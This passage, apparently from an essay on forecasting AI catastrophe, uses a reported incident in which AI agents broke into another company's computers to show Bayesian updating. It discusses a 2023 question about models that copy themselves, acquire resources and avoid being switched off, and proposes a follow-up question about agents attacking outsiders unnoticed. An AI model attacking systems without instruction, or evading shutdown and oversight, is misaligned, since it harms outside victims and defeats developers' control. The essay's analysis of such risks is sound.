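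They differ over how surprising the incident would be if the danger were small. Suppose the worried person thinks such a break-in had a 60 per cent chance of happening by now if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 30 per cent chance if it is not. The ratio is 2, so her estimate of the chance of catastrophe should rise from 20 to 33 per cent. The sceptic thinks careless companies would probably have had such an accident in either case, and gives 50 and 45 per cent. His ratio is 1.1, so his estimate should rise from 0.2 to 0.22 per cent. Neither is unreasonable, but both chose their numbers after the event, when it is easy to believe they had expected it all along.

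The 2023 question is a fairer standard because people on both sides committed to it before anyone knew what would happen. To meet it, an evaluator would have to conclude that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The break-in alone is not enough, because an attack on another company's computers does not establish all three abilities. The sceptics who promised to raise their estimates tenfold therefore do not have to yet. But the incident gives little comfort to the concerned participants who had said that a positive finding would reassure them because evaluators would have caught the problem in time, since the victim caught this one.

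Two people who disagree about the break-in can still use it to write a better question about the next one. They might ask whether, by the end of 2027, an independent investigator will report that AI agents attacked an outside organisation without being instructed to, and that their developer failed to notice for at least a day. Each would write down how likely they think this is and how much it would change their view. They would also need a rule for what happens if the developer refuses to let anyone see its records. They might agree to count a refusal as a yes, because if it cancelled the question, the developer could decide whether the test takes place.
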